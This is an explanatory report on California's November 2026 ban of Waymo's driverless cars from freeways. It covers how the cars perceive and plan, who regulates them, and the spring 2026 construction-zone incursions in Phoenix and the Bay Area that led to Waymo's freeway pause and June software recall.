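# California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, and Waymo's nationwide freeway pause

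## How Waymo's cars drive and who regulates them

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from every freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones with workers and equipment present, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Shortly afterwards Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the rest of the United States. Both steps became public on 17 November. Waymo said the latest cases, on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, involved no injuries or collisions. Its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

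Waymo runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. "Driverless" means that nobody sits in the driver's seat. The sensors, computers and software that do all the driving make up an automated driving system (ADS), and Waymo calls its own the Waymo Driver. A test car may have the same equipment, but the law treats it differently when a trained specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. After the ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists in the cars, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

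### From sensors to steering

Cameras capture colour, which helps the car identify traffic lights, brake lights and the lettering on signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance and shape of objects, by day or night. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It picks up less detail than lidar, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. External microphones pick up sirens.

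Waymo had two versions of this equipment in service in 2026. The fifth-generation system, on the Jaguar I-PACE electric SUV, has 29 cameras and five lidars. The sixth-generation system has 13 cameras and four lidars, with 42 per cent fewer sensors in total, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. It is fitted to the Ojai, a van that Waymo builds on a base vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Geely, as eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reported. Waymo (2024) said the new system's sensors would reach up to 500 metres in every direction, a distance that a car at 65 miles an hour covers in about 17 seconds. Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with the new system in February, and by August any rider in San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles could get an Ojai, according to Washenko (2026),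 in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

Waymo's cars use a detailed map as well as their sensors. Before Waymo opens a city, it sends cars through the streets to build this three-dimensional map, which includes lane edges, kerbs, traffic lights, signs and speed limits. On the road, the software compares live lidar data with the map to locate the car to within centimetres, far more precisely than satellite navigation can. The map also shows the software where to expect lanes. If cones block one of them, the sensor data won't match the map, and the software has to follow the cones.

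The software next classifies the objects around the car (truck, cyclist, cone, pedestrian) and predicts several courses that each one able to move might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each course. To choose a path, it generates many candidates for its own car, scores them for collision risk, compliance with traffic law, progress and comfort, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. This cycle repeats many times a second. Neural networks do much of this work, and the steps are less distinct than this description suggests, but separating them helps to locate a fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed its spring 2026 freeway failures to not recognising the construction zone (perception), wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards (choice of path), or both.

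When the software cannot resolve a scene, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who look at the camera images and give the car information or guidance. They might confirm which lanes are closed or propose a way around an obstruction. The ADS uses their answer as one more input and keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. This exchange takes time, so it suits a car stopped at a blocked junction better than one moving at freeway speed. Even so, Waymo told NHTSA in July that it had made more remote assistance available for cars that end up inside a freeway work zone.

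An ADS's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to drive. The domain can include or exclude freeways and heavy rain. In California, Waymo describes the domain when it applies for a permit, and it may not go beyond what the DMV approves. It can set narrower limits, however, and change them at short notice by sending new instructions to the fleet. Waymo did this in response to flooded roads in spring 2026. NHTSA recorded that by 20 April the company had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car, while a full remedy was still under development. Waymo can stop using freeways in the same way, without bringing cars into a workshop. The software plans routes on other roads, and passengers have longer rides.

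### Fleet and service in late 2026

The best figure for the size of Waymo's fleet comes from its November 2026 recalls, which covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. That appears to be every driverless car the company has, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In June, Waymo had counted 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway operation. In October, Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and Waymo's target for the end of 2026 at 8,000.

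Sources differ on how many places Waymo's cars serve. Potter gives 15 metropolitan areas, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives 15 cities. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in the CNN report *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 "operating areas" and credits the company. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The 15 areas are then the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

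It is less clear which places the count of 13 leaves out. CNN's 13 include Austin, so the missing two can't be Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's service runs through Uber's app. The figure may be old, or it may omit places where Waymo was still letting riders in gradually. For instance, Waymo had been carrying passengers in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa for some time, but it opened the service there to anyone with the app only on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). Fifteen is the better count of places where a member of the public could ride in a driverless Waymo in November.

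The sources do agree that Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Most of its cars are also in these areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates from around the beginning of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Miami. That makes at least 3,100 cars in the freeway markets, two thirds of them in California. Atlanta had another 200 or more, and no other city had many more than a hundred.

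California also has the best ridership figures, because the state makes robotaxi companies report them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was its busiest month in the state so far. Nearly half the miles had no passenger in the car. Robotaxis driving empty to their next customer can also enter closed lanes, so the number of rides understates how much driving the DMV had to worry about.

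### How road crews close a freeway lane

A work zone is a stretch of road where crews have closed or altered lanes or ramps for construction. Its layout follows a national pattern set out in the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which states adopt with their own changes. On a freeway, the first orange diamond-shaped sign typically warns of road work about a mile before the closure, and later signs show which lane is ending. A slanting row of cones or drums, called a taper, then guides traffic out of the closing lane, usually with a large board of flashing lights in the shape of an arrow.

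For speeds of 45 miles an hour and above, the manual gives the minimum length of a taper that merges one lane into another as

L = W × S,

where L is the length in feet, W the width of the closed lane in feet and S the speed in miles an hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 miles an hour needs a taper of 780 feet, or about 240 metres. Past the taper, the cones run in a straight line along the edge of the closed lane until the work ends. The manual's guidance on spacing is one foot per mile an hour in the taper and two feet per mile an hour along the straight. At 65 miles an hour, then, a crew can leave 65 feet between cones in the taper and 130 feet beyond it, although a state can ask for closer spacing.

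A 130-foot gap between cones would hold eight cars end to end. Nothing physical stops a car from driving through it, so the closure works because drivers treat a row of separate cones as a continuous edge. Closed ramps rely on the same understanding. Crews put a "ramp closed" sign at or before the entrance and set out cones or barricades, sometimes with an opening for their own trucks. Many closures last one night, and the permanent map of the road is correct again by morning. An incursion is a vehicle's entry into a lane, ramp or work zone that is closed to traffic. Automated drivers have difficulty with these places, and human drivers also commit incursions.

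### Who controls what

More than one agency licenses robotaxis. In California, the DMV decides whether a driverless car may be on a public road at all. It issues separate permits for testing with a person behind the wheel, for testing without one, and for deployment, meaning operation for the public. Waymo's service depends on the deployment permit, which the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke. On 11 November, the DMV added a limit on freeway driving to that permit.

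To charge fares, a robotaxi company needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like passenger services and requires the company to have a DMV permit first. Hubbard's ride counts come from the quarterly reports that the commission collects. Two other state agencies deal directly with freeways but don't license robotaxis. The California Department of Transportation runs the roads and closes lanes on them, and the California Highway Patrol polices them.

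The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicle as a product. It writes safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve cars before they go on sale, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance, and it does not license drivers, whether human or software. A federal recall applies wherever the cars are, while the DMV has authority only in California. Each of the other states where Waymo operates has its own rules.

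In California, the state regulates driverless cars, so a mayor or city council cannot keep Waymo off the streets. When San Francisco's officials objected in August 2023 to paid robotaxi service around the clock, the Public Utilities Commission approved it anyway. Cities do control their own property, most importantly their airports. San Antonio's director of airports joined in announcing Waymo's service to the terminals, but other cities can withhold access until Waymo agrees to their terms.

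### What a recall means when the product is software

Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but the company usually makes the decision. On 8 June 2026, Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, decided to recall the fifth-generation system because it could let cars drive into freeway work zones. Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA's reply, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

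The recall procedure was designed for faults such as bad brakes in privately owned cars, and it fits a robotaxi fleet oddly. A recall for a bad batch of parts may cover many cars of which only a few have the fault, but Waymo reported the defect in all 3,871 of its systems, as one would expect with a fault in shared software. NHTSA said in its reply that the remedy would be free and gave a telephone hotline for owners, but Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify and paid for its own repair. The recall still creates a public record and requires Waymo to send the agency eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones.

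Software recalls seldom take Waymo's cars off the road. Waymo either installs new code across the fleet or tightens the cars' operating limits while engineers write the code. Sometimes Waymo finishes the fix before it files the recall. On 10 December 2025, it filed a recall because its cars could set off again too early after stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights. Every affected car already had the new software by then, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

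A recall is complete once the company has installed its remedy, whether or not the remedy works. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier fix was adequate, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

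## The opening of freeway rides, November 2025 to March 2026

Waymo launched its driverless ride service in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), but did not take paying passengers on freeways for the next five years. On 12 November 2025 it began offering freeway rides to some customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A Waymo spokesperson said it appeared to be the first company in the US to carry paying passengers on freeways with no specialist in the car, according to *Waymo says its self-driving taxis will take customers on freeways*, an NBC News report copied by NBC News Clone. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026.

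### Why freeways looked like the easy part

Waymo's order of work, city streets first and freeways second, was the reverse of what most engineers would once have predicted. Freeways have almost no pedestrians or cyclists, no cross traffic, and no unprotected turns, in which a car turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Most of the time a car only has to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*). Many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, therefore tried freeways before streets. By 2013, the Google project that became Waymo had a car that could drive on freeways with an employee supervising.

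The belief that freeways are easier for driverless cars than city streets was still common when the rides began. Rahul Jain, who directs a centre for autonomy and AI at the University of Southern California, told LAist's *We took a self-driving Waymo car for a test ride* that city driving was more challenging and that a car on a freeway was "relatively unencumbered". By November 2026, Andrew Hawkins of The Verge was calling this belief a mistaken assumption of the whole industry, in a passage quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

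Jain's point holds for ordinary driving, but the difficulty is rare events, which matter much more once nobody sits behind the wheel. To use invented figures, suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 freeway miles. A test driver could go for weeks without stepping in, and might reasonably call the system excellent. A thousand driverless cars, each driving 50 freeway miles a day, would make five such mistakes daily. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup and at scale, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

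Mistakes are more dangerous at freeway speeds. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and it covers about 290 metres in ten seconds rather than about 110, so its software has to interpret the road much further ahead. Wendy Ju, who studies information science and design at Cornell University, made this point to NBC News and called freeways more controlled than city streets in some respects and riskier in others. A car whose software can't interpret a situation can usually stop on a quiet street and wait for help, but if it stops in a freeway lane, another vehicle may hit it from behind.

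### How Waymo prepared

Waymo moved onto freeways in stages. It first tested heavy trucks and cars with specialists behind the wheel, and it increased its freeway tests with passenger cars in 2023. By the start of 2024, it had driven millions of automated freeway miles with specialists on board, by its own count. That January, Waymo announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) that it would remove the specialists and let employees hail driverless freeway rides around Phoenix. Employee rides on Los Angeles freeways followed a year later. By the public launch, Waymo had been carrying employees and their guests on freeways for well over a year.

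Waymo used a closed testing facility to stage a few events that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for on a public road, including an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle. Its engineers then recreated events from the road and the test track in simulation and reran them, changing one variable after another. They could also simulate scenes they had invented. Simulation lets engineers test a near-collision at many speeds and distances without risking anyone, though they still have to think of the kind of event to test.

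Waymo also tested failures of the car itself. Each car runs on two computer systems, and if one crashes, the other takes over and drives to an exit. Nick Pelly, a senior director of engineering at Waymo, compared this to a person losing half their vision and brain capacity and still driving safely. In heavy rain, a car might take ordinary streets instead of the freeway.

According to *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo officials told Baron that the company had also worked with the California Highway Patrol before the launch. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reported that the two had developed protocols for the service. This preparation was sensible because Highway Patrol officers would have to deal with any stranded robotaxi.

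In its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), Waymo based its case for readiness on "millions of miles logged on freeways", together with testing and operational preparation. It did not give the exact mileage or say how much of it was driven without a specialist. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, but most of them were on city streets. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Baron that low-speed miles "don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds". He added that Waymo changed its software so often that its past record was not a sure guide to its future one.

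### What Waymo said about rare events and construction

Waymo did not mention work zones in its November 2025 announcement, where it wrote that its cars had been "skillfully handling highway dynamics" and that it had worked closely with safety officials. It had not mentioned them in January 2024 either, when it wrote that years of freeway driving had informed its approach to rare events.

In a briefing for reporters, Waymo staff showed video of cars dealing with flooding, animals on the road and other vehicles skidding on water. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineer, said that construction and police activity could also be different on freeways, according to Baron. He said Waymo had studied all these hazards deeply and "made sure" that its system "can handle them all". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the two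 incidents that preceded the DMV's order involved a construction zone and Highway Patrol cars slowing traffic.

It is unclear how much construction Waymo had in mind. The NBC report lists the narrower "construction on shoulders" among the hazards that Waymo had studied. Work on the shoulder, the strip beside the traffic lanes, usually leaves the lanes where the car's map shows them, whereas closing a lane or ramp makes the map wrong. Waymo must have met many closures in millions of miles of freeway driving, so it probably didn't overlook them altogether. It is more likely that its cars handled most of them and its tests gave too little warning about the rest. Either way, Kreitmann's assurance was too strong, because the first known incursions came within six months.

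Reporters who tried the service were unlikely to find such a fault. An NBC reporter rode for 40 minutes around Northern California without incident, and the car avoided a driver who tried to cross a solid white line at an exit. A Chronicle reporter watched another Waymo wait behind a food truck that had its indicator on, then pass it after several seconds when the truck hadn't changed lanes.

LAist's two reporters, who rode in Los Angeles on 19 December, were also pleasantly surprised overall. But towards the end of a trip, their car jerked to the left three times as if to merge, returning to the far right lane each time, with no obstacle in sight. The reporters thought the car seemed confused by the lanes, though one odd manoeuvre in light use is weak evidence about safety.

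Other drivers were more likely to notice the cars' speed. The car LAist rode in reached about 55 miles an hour while others passed it on the right. Waymo said its cars would keep to the speed limit, but its staff differed slightly on how strictly. A product manager told NBC that the cars would not exceed a 65 mile-an-hour limit except in extraordinary circumstances, while a spokesperson told Baron that a car following the traffic might sometimes reach 68.

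### Permission and rollout

Waymo already had its DMV permit when the Public Utilities Commission approved its freeway driving in March 2024, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company did not offer freeway rides to paying customers until 20 months later. It could have started sooner but chose to keep testing.

Local officials had no vote on the launch. Dave Cortese, a state senator for much of Santa Clara County, had long objected to their having no vote on such decisions. Shortly before the launch, and without knowing of the freeway plans, he told Baron that Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding as fast as it could with little local control. David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor who had opposed Waymo but later came to support it, said he was "torn" about seeing its cars on freeways.

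In the three launch markets, Waymo first offered freeway rides to customers who had opted in to new features in its app, and said it would admit more over time while it watched how the cars behaved. It sent a car by freeway only when that route was "meaningfully faster". The service ran 24 hours a day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The cars could therefore be on the road at night, when crews often close lanes because traffic is light.

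At the launch, Waymo named Austin and Atlanta as places where it would expand freeway driving, but Miami got freeway rides before either. Waymo opened its Miami service in January 2026 to a limited group of riders, without freeway rides (Dahlberg, *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami*, 2026). At the end of March, the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix were still the only markets with freeway rides. In mid-April, Waymo opened the Miami service to everyone and added Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways (WLRN, *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride*, 2026). Riders could request early freeway access through the app (WSVN, *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access*, 2026).

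Austin was the last city where Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. On 28 April 2026, Waymo was still testing on the city's freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management, would not give a date for riders, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Public freeway rides began there some time between that interview and the November 2026 pause. Atlanta still had no public freeway rides when the pause began.

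### What freeway access was worth

In 2023 a YouTuber in Phoenix raced a Waymo against a Tesla over a 21-mile trip. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes. The Waymo stayed on ordinary streets and needed nearly 55, according to Lee. This was a single race, but Waymo has claimed similar time savings. The company said that a trip from Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport to north Scottsdale could be 50 per cent faster by freeway, and in the Bay Area freeways cut some journey times by as much as half. Faster trips also help the company because each car can collect its next passenger sooner.

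The gain was largest where a service area was long or spread out. On launch day Waymo also joined its Bay Area zones into one network of about 260 square miles, from San Francisco down the Peninsula to San Jose. At the pace of the Waymo in the Phoenix race, a ride of nearly 50 miles between the two cities would take about two hours on ordinary streets, and few people would pay for that. In Miami, the expressways shortened trips such as Coral Gables to Brickell and Wynwood to Miami Beach. Without freeways, even short trips could be roundabout. When reporters tried Waymo in Austin in March 2025, the car took Lamar, a city street, to a grocery store because it could not use the Mopac expressway, according to Axios' *What it's like to ride in a self-driving car* (2025).

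Freeways were even more useful for airport trips, since airports tend to lie at the edge of a city and passengers have planes to catch. Waymo called airports "a top destination" in its *2025 year in review* (2025). It started serving San Jose's airport on the day of the freeway launch, with a $4 surcharge. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* noted that San Jose's was Waymo's second major airport, after Phoenix's, and its first in California. Waymo had received a pilot permit for San Francisco's airport in September.

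Lee judged that freeway access turned Waymo from a novelty into a serious rival to Uber and Lyft, whose human drivers could always use freeways. It also put Waymo ahead of other robotaxi companies. Tesla still had an employee in every commercial car in November 2025, and Lee knew of no public freeway service from Amazon's Zoox. Waymo kept planning its expansion around freeways after the incidents of spring 2026. It opened its Dallas service to everyone that August and said it would soon begin driverless testing on the city's freeways, so that riders could reach Love Field airport efficiently.

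## Closed ramps in Phoenix and closed lanes in San Francisco, April and May 2026

On Saturday 11 April 2026, five months after Waymo began carrying paying passengers on freeways, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and into a work zone. Five more incursions followed in the city on Sunday 19 April. On Monday 18 May, seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fullest account of these 13 incursions is the 17 June version of Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. It covers them in two paragraphs and does not give the roads, times of day or car speeds, or mention passengers.

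News reports counted the incidents slightly differently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported "at least 13" and placed seven of them in San Francisco, while Waymo's report placed them in the wider Bay Area. Quartz described a single incident on 18 May involving seven cars, but Waymo used the plural "events". Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported more than a dozen incidents.

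Waymo's report supports a total of 13, counting six events in Phoenix and seven vehicles in the Bay Area, but Waymo did not specify whether the Phoenix events involved six different cars. There may also have been more incidents, because Waymo told NHTSA that it had considered "these and other events" before it stopped freeway driving in May. The other events may be the Phoenix cases or incidents that Waymo left out.

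### Phoenix: missed signs

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs for closed ramps and drove past them into scheduled construction zones. Transport agencies already share details of their roadworks through data exchanges that vehicles can connect to, as Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies explained in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Waymo did not tell NHTSA whether its cars had received notice of these closures, without which they depended on the signs at the ramps.

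Five incursions in one day seem like a lot for a city where Waymo had been driving on freeways for years. The simplest explanation would be that all five happened at the same ramp, because the cars run the same software, and if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. Waymo did not say whether the incursions happened at the same ramp.

Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings on 20 April, the day after the five incursions. It also reviewed the 11 April case then, and the report mentions no action on that case in the preceding nine days. Waymo may have seen it as an isolated error because it involved one car missing one sign.

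The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of and response to freeway closures. Waymo did not say when the restriction began or ended, or whether it applied only in Phoenix. Waymo's cars were using Bay Area freeways on 18 May, so the restriction had either ended there by then or never applied there.

It isn't clear what the mitigations were. "Operational" suggests changes in how Waymo ran the fleet, such as routing cars away from scheduled closures, rather than new driving software. Waymo's July update to NHTSA supports this reading by listing operational changes for planned work zones separately from software changes. If so, Waymo's software was probably not much better in May than in April at interpreting an unexpected closure.

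### The Bay Area: through the cones

The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway. They drove between cones marking the closure of the lane next to theirs and entered lanes where construction was under way. In its report, Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

A car that doesn't recognise the work zone treats the closed lane as an ordinary empty lane, and may move into it because traffic there seems lighter. A car that ranks hazards wrongly may detect every cone and still drive through them. For example, if a truck ahead brakes hard while other vehicles squeeze in from the side, staying in lane risks a collision, and the lane beyond the cones looks clear. If the software gives the closure too little weight when it scores the possible paths, the path through the cones gets the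 best score.

Better cone detection would not fix the ranking fault. Waymo also could not forbid its cars to cross a line of cones, because knocking one over is sometimes safer than hitting a stopped truck. The software has to weigh a hazard it has detected against workers and machinery that may be out of view further along the closed lane.

Neither fault fully explains what the cars did after entering the work zones. Waymo described the defect as one that could let a car enter a work zone and "drive at speed" inside it. A car that swerved through the cones to avoid a collision should have slowed down afterwards if it had detected that it was in a work zone. Cars that kept their speed either still hadn't recognised the work zone or lacked adequate instructions for driving in one. The software that Waymo installed in June addressed both recognition and ranking, and made cars slow down when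 they detected that they might be in a work zone.

Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars had each fault. The federal form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the June and July versions. For Phoenix, Waymo mentioned only the failure to recognise signs.

### Elliot Slade's ride

The most detailed description of an incursion comes from Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident who was riding back to the city with his fiancée. Waymo's report doesn't identify passengers, but he was probably in one of the seven cars, because he posted on 19 May that the ride had happened "tonight".

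Slade told ABC7 Los Angeles that the car had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when it came to a construction zone with signs, lights and cones. It tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, and he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the work zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood, and Slade went home in an Uber.

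His posts that night were more dramatic. According to the San Francisco news site SFist (2026), he wrote that the car had swerved around huge trucks and "sped away from the cops", and that he had thought he was about to die. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge, because the lanes "were kind of all merging".

This account comes from one frightened passenger, and Waymo has not confirmed the chase or the swerving in its report. The report does support his account of a gap in the cones, active construction and a car driving at speed. The detail about merging lanes also fits the ranking fault, since a car might leave its lane to avoid merging vehicles. Slade's impression that the car was escaping from the police is weaker evidence, because a passenger in the back seat could not easily tell whether it was fleeing or just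 ignoring the siren. Waymo does seem to have found a weakness in how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, because its June software also improved that response when a car detects that it may be in a work zone.

SFist reported that a second video Slade posted showed a remote operator at Waymo taking over the car before the trouble began. Taken literally, this conflicts with Waymo's account of remote assistance, in which staff advise but do not drive. More likely, the car had requested help as it struggled to merge. In that case, a staff member may have been looking at the camera images shortly before the car drove through the cones. Waymo's description of the 13 incursions does not mention remote staff.

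### The pause of 19 May

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incursions, and stopped freeway driving until Waymo could identify and address "the root causes". This condition was stricter than in April, when operational changes had been enough, and it implies that the committee did not yet know why the cars had entered the closed lanes.

The pause became public on Thursday 21 May. Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026) reported that it covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only places with freeway rides at the time. Bad weather was disrupting Waymo's service in Atlanta and Texas that week, and some reports conflated the two problems. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, for instance, linked the freeway pause to flooded roads as well as construction zones. Waymo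 kept its cars running on Miami's ordinary streets.

In its statement, Waymo attributed the pause to "recent technical learnings" that it was adding to its software, and cited no particular incident. Reporters connected the pause with Slade's video. The number of incursions became public only with the recall in June.

Waymo also said in May that its cars safely got through construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". Over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, that would make at least 380,000 trips through work zones, or one reported incursion for every 29,000. But the claim covered all construction zones, most of which were probably on city streets, where Waymo does most of its driving. Waymo did not say how many freeway closures its cars had encountered, which one would need to know to judge the freeway problem.

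### Who imposed the pause?

In November, the DMV cited the events of May as a reason for its ban. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He did not say who had imposed the restrictions, and a reader could take him to mean the DMV. But Waymo said in a June statement, quoted by Quartz, that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and "proactively notified state and federal regulators".

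The evidence favours Waymo's version. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes both the April and the May restrictions to the Field Safety Committee and mentions no state order. This is Waymo's own account, but the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 8 June, gives it some independent support.

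According to this paper, the DMV had acted against only two makers of automated vehicles since it began to authorise them: Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A freeway restriction on Waymo would have been a third case, and only three weeks old, so a paper about the DMV's new enforcement powers would be expected to mention it. The omission is good evidence that the DMV had imposed no such restriction, but not proof, because the paper is careless in places (it gives inconsistent numbers of companies with deployment permits).

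The DMV had the power to restrict Waymo in May. Until 28 April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but new regulations then allowed it to limit a company's fleet, hours or types of road. The pause also covered Phoenix and Miami, but that doesn't rule out an order from California, since Waymo's November pause also reached beyond the state.

A voluntary pause can also involve pressure from a regulator. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine, the DMV worked with the company on a "voluntary" 50% cut to its fleet. Waymo says it notified state regulators in May, so the DMV may have asked for a pause or let Waymo know it expected one. Neither Groveman's remarks nor Waymo's statements mention such a request.

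Groveman was most likely referring to restrictions that Waymo had placed on itself. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) also reports the DMV's remark about earlier restrictions but describes the May halt as Waymo's own. Waymo could lift its own restriction once it was satisfied with the repair, but a company under a formal DMV restriction has to submit data on how it has fixed the problem and ask the department to lift the restriction.

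## The June recall, the software fix and the return to freeways

Waymo's Safety Board took up the incursions on 1 June 2026, 13 days after the company paused freeway driving. The board asked for more information on how the cars performed around work zones. On 8 June it reviewed that information and decided to conduct a recall. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA on 12 June. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* mistakenly gives 8 June, the date of the decision, as the filing date.

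Waymo called the recall voluntary, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. NHTSA had not ordered it, but Waymo had to file once it had found a safety defect. The recall had no immediate effect on the road because the cars were already off the freeways. It mainly committed Waymo to making a repair and giving some public account of it.

### Why Waymo put the defect rate at 100 per cent

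Waymo reported on the federal recall form that the recall involved 3,871 cars and that 100 per cent of them had the defect. They were all counted as defective because they ran the faulty software, whether or not they had driven into a work zone.

Waymo recalled every fifth-generation system capable of driverless freeway operation, which it identified from its own records of each vehicle's software and capabilities. The production dates in the report run from 17 March 2022 to 19 May 2026, the day the pause began. Cars that Waymo equipped later presumably fell outside the recall because they had never been allowed on freeways without a specialist.

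The same test probably explains why the June recall left out the sixth-generation system, which had been driving without specialists since February. Waymo wrote that the products outside the recall could not drive themselves on freeways. The newer system's absence from the recall therefore doesn't show that it handled work zones any better.

### From a promised remedy to an installed one

NHTSA's file contains versions of Waymo's report dated 17 June and 2 July. The defect and chronology are worded identically in both, but the remedy is different. In June, Waymo promised software that would help cars avoid entering a work zone and detect when they were inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". It said it would update the report once it had deployed a remedy. In July, it reported that it had begun installing new software on 16 June and that every car capable of driverless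 operation had it by 29 June.

The installation began a day before the date on the version of the report that describes the fix as still to come. Waymo most likely wrote that text for its original report of 12 June. News coverage was inconsistent as a result. The Next Web described the fix as still under development, while a Reuters story of 18 June, published in Claims Journal as *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), reported that Waymo had updated the software. Both were partly right, because the rollout was under way.

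The first installation came only eight days after the Safety Board's decision, so Waymo's engineers must have started work before the decision, probably soon after the pause began in May.

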